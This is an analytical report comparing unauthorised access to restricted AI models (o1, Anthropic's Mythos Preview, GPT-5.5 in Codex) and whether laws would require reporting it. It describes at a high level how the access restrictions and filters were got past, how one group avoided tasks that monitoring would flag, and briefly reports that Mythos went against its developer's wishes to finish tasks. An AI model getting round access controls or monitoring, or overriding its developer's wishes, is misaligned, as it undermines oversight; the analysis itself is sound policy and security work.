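Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman called the company's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", but also that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla's result is better evidence of what the model could do, because Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor.

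Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gotten past the restriction on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They belonged to a Discord channel for collecting information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, they supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is much stronger evidence than the screenshots in the o1 case because the reporters could see the model working.

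One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where the model was hosted. Both cases therefore involved guesswork, but a correct guess was enough to reach o1, while the Mythos group also needed access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

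The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's report that the group stuck to harmless tasks. The Next Web describes the group as motivated by curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reports that its members avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Both explanations may be true. If the second is, Anthropic's monitoring influenced what the group did even though it apparently failed to catch them.

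In Anthropic's first response, a spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". These vendors help develop its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

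Anthropic gave a fuller account in its August 14 risk report. According to ai.rud.is's summary, contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not access any model weights, and no customer data was exposed.

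This is almost certainly the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the model, the month, the access through a vendor and the length of that access all match. However, the press described one contractor's credentials, while Anthropic described several contractors and a software flaw. The key may explain the claim by Bloomberg's source that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, although it is not known which other models the key gave access to.

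The dates suggest that Anthropic found out from Bloomberg or at about the same time. April 7 to April 21 is two weeks, and the company referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access" in its first statement. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group still had access, but he was relaying Bloomberg's story, and his claim was probably out of date by then.

Ninety minutes is a fast response, but it is counted from when Anthropic learned of the problem. If hobbyists could use the model for two weeks without being stopped, it is reasonable to worry that a more careful intruder could have done the same. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, went further, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. He gave no evidence for that, and the group's access doesn't show that China had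 access.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found no malicious activity on Mythos, which fits the group's account of itself. But Anthropic could report only activity that it detected or later found in its records, and the records from its vendors had a serious gap.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. It is not clear whether the key that gave access to Mythos Preview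 had the same exemption. If it did, the group was using Anthropic's most restricted model without one of its main safeguards.

### GPT-5.5 in Codex

The Codex exposure became public on April 22, the day after Bloomberg's story. PiunikaWeb (2026), a site that covers software updates and bugs, reported that some Codex users on OpenAI's Pro plan had seen an internal menu of models. The menu listed GPT-5.5, "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several checkpoints called "glacier-alpha".

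Some users apparently ran GPT-5.5 before the menu disappeared. One developer said it had solved in three minutes a problem that had held them up for four hours. Another had it design a web page, and others found that it was faster and used fewer tokens. There are no similar reports about the other models, so users may have seen only their names.

The evidence that users ran the model is weaker than the evidence that they saw its name in the menu. A screenshot proves that the name appeared, but the server could still have refused their requests or passed them to another model. The users' impressions of speed and quality suggest that they reached a new model, but they knew which name they had selected, and people who expect an improvement tend to notice one. If their posts are accurate, OpenAI showed the menu to the wrong people and also let their requests through, whereas in the o1 case the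 menu was correct and only the access check failed.

PiunikaWeb says only that the access disappeared quickly, and OpenAI published no timeline. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 for paying subscribers on Thursday, April 23, so the leak gave users at most a day or two with the model before all those subscribers could use it.

A mistake during launch preparations is a more likely explanation for the leaked menu than a deliberate bid for attention, which some users suspected. Altman had been hinting at a Thursday launch while courting Anthropic customers who were angry about a change to their subscriptions, but if OpenAI wanted to advertise GPT-5.5, it had no obvious reason to list several unfinished models with internal code names beside it.

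### What the restrictions were for

| | o1 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people got access | Changed the model name in a web address | Used a contractor's access and guessed where the model was hosted | Picked it from a menu |
| How long it lasted | About two hours | About two weeks | Unknown, but brief |
| How the public learned | Users posted about it | Bloomberg reported it | Users posted about it |
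| How dangerous the developer thought it | "Medium" risk, in a rating published a month later | Capable of enabling serious cyberattacks | Acceptable for release to subscribers a day or two later |
| Was the restriction the safety measure? | Partly, while testing continued | Yes | Apparently not |

The public posts about o1 and GPT-5.5 probably helped end those exposures, because they let OpenAI find out within minutes. The Mythos group kept its access within a private forum, and that access lasted more than 150 times as long as the access to o1. A company that relies on outsiders to reveal its mistakes will learn sooner about the exposures people publicize than about those they keep private.

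The consequences also depend on whether and when the users would have been given access anyway. They got GPT-5.5 a day or two early and o1 about five weeks early. Some protections for o1 may have been unfinished, so the restriction had some safety value, but OpenAI intended to give subscribers the model once it was ready. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, so its restriction would have had to hold for much longer.

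Anthropic's later releases show how much the company relied on choosing its users. It offered the same weights as two products: Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for invited organisations. According to ai.rud.is, the difference is that Fable 5 has broader filters. Someone who got past the invitation system would therefore have got the less filtered model Anthropic gave to people it trusted.

In April, Anthropic was mainly concerned that people might misuse Mythos Preview. In its assessment of the risk from the model's own behaviour, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". It had seen the model go against the company's wishes in order to finish difficult tasks, but did not think this greatly raised the risk of serious harm. Limiting access was therefore a sensible response to the main danger and the most important protection, but it failed. It was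 fortunate that the group used the model harmlessly, since Anthropic had no say in who its members were.

### Would a developer have to report a case like this?

The main reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union would probably not require a developer to report a brief exposure of a hosted model that caused no known harm. The rules focus on injuries, stolen weights and serious attacks, though a regulator could read them differently. None of them applied when users reached o1 in November 2024.

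California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
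- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

None of these covers people who use a hosted model without permission but do no harm. Even the theft of a model's weights falls under the first part only if someone is hurt. On this reading, Anthropic did not have to report the Mythos access to California, although the company considered the model too dangerous to release.

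New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 was broader than California's law. It covered unauthorised use of a model, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Mythos access might well have met that test, because it gave a powerful hacking tool to people Anthropic had not chosen. The o1 exposure probably would not have. But amendments in 2026 brought New York's definition close to California's, so a developer would probably not have to report either kind of case once the law takes effect.

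The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering the Mythos case. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code defines these mostly by actual harm, such as deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. But it also sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights.

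The o1 exposure was a permission error that OpenAI corrected within hours, and it is hard to call that a serious breach if nobody used the model to cause harm. The same goes for the Codex menu. In the Mythos case, contractors exploited a software flaw to get a key, and outsiders then used a restricted hacking model for two weeks. They took no weights and did no known damage, so Anthropic could argue that the breach was not serious. The AI Office could reply that the model's abilities made it serious, and a cautious developer would report it.
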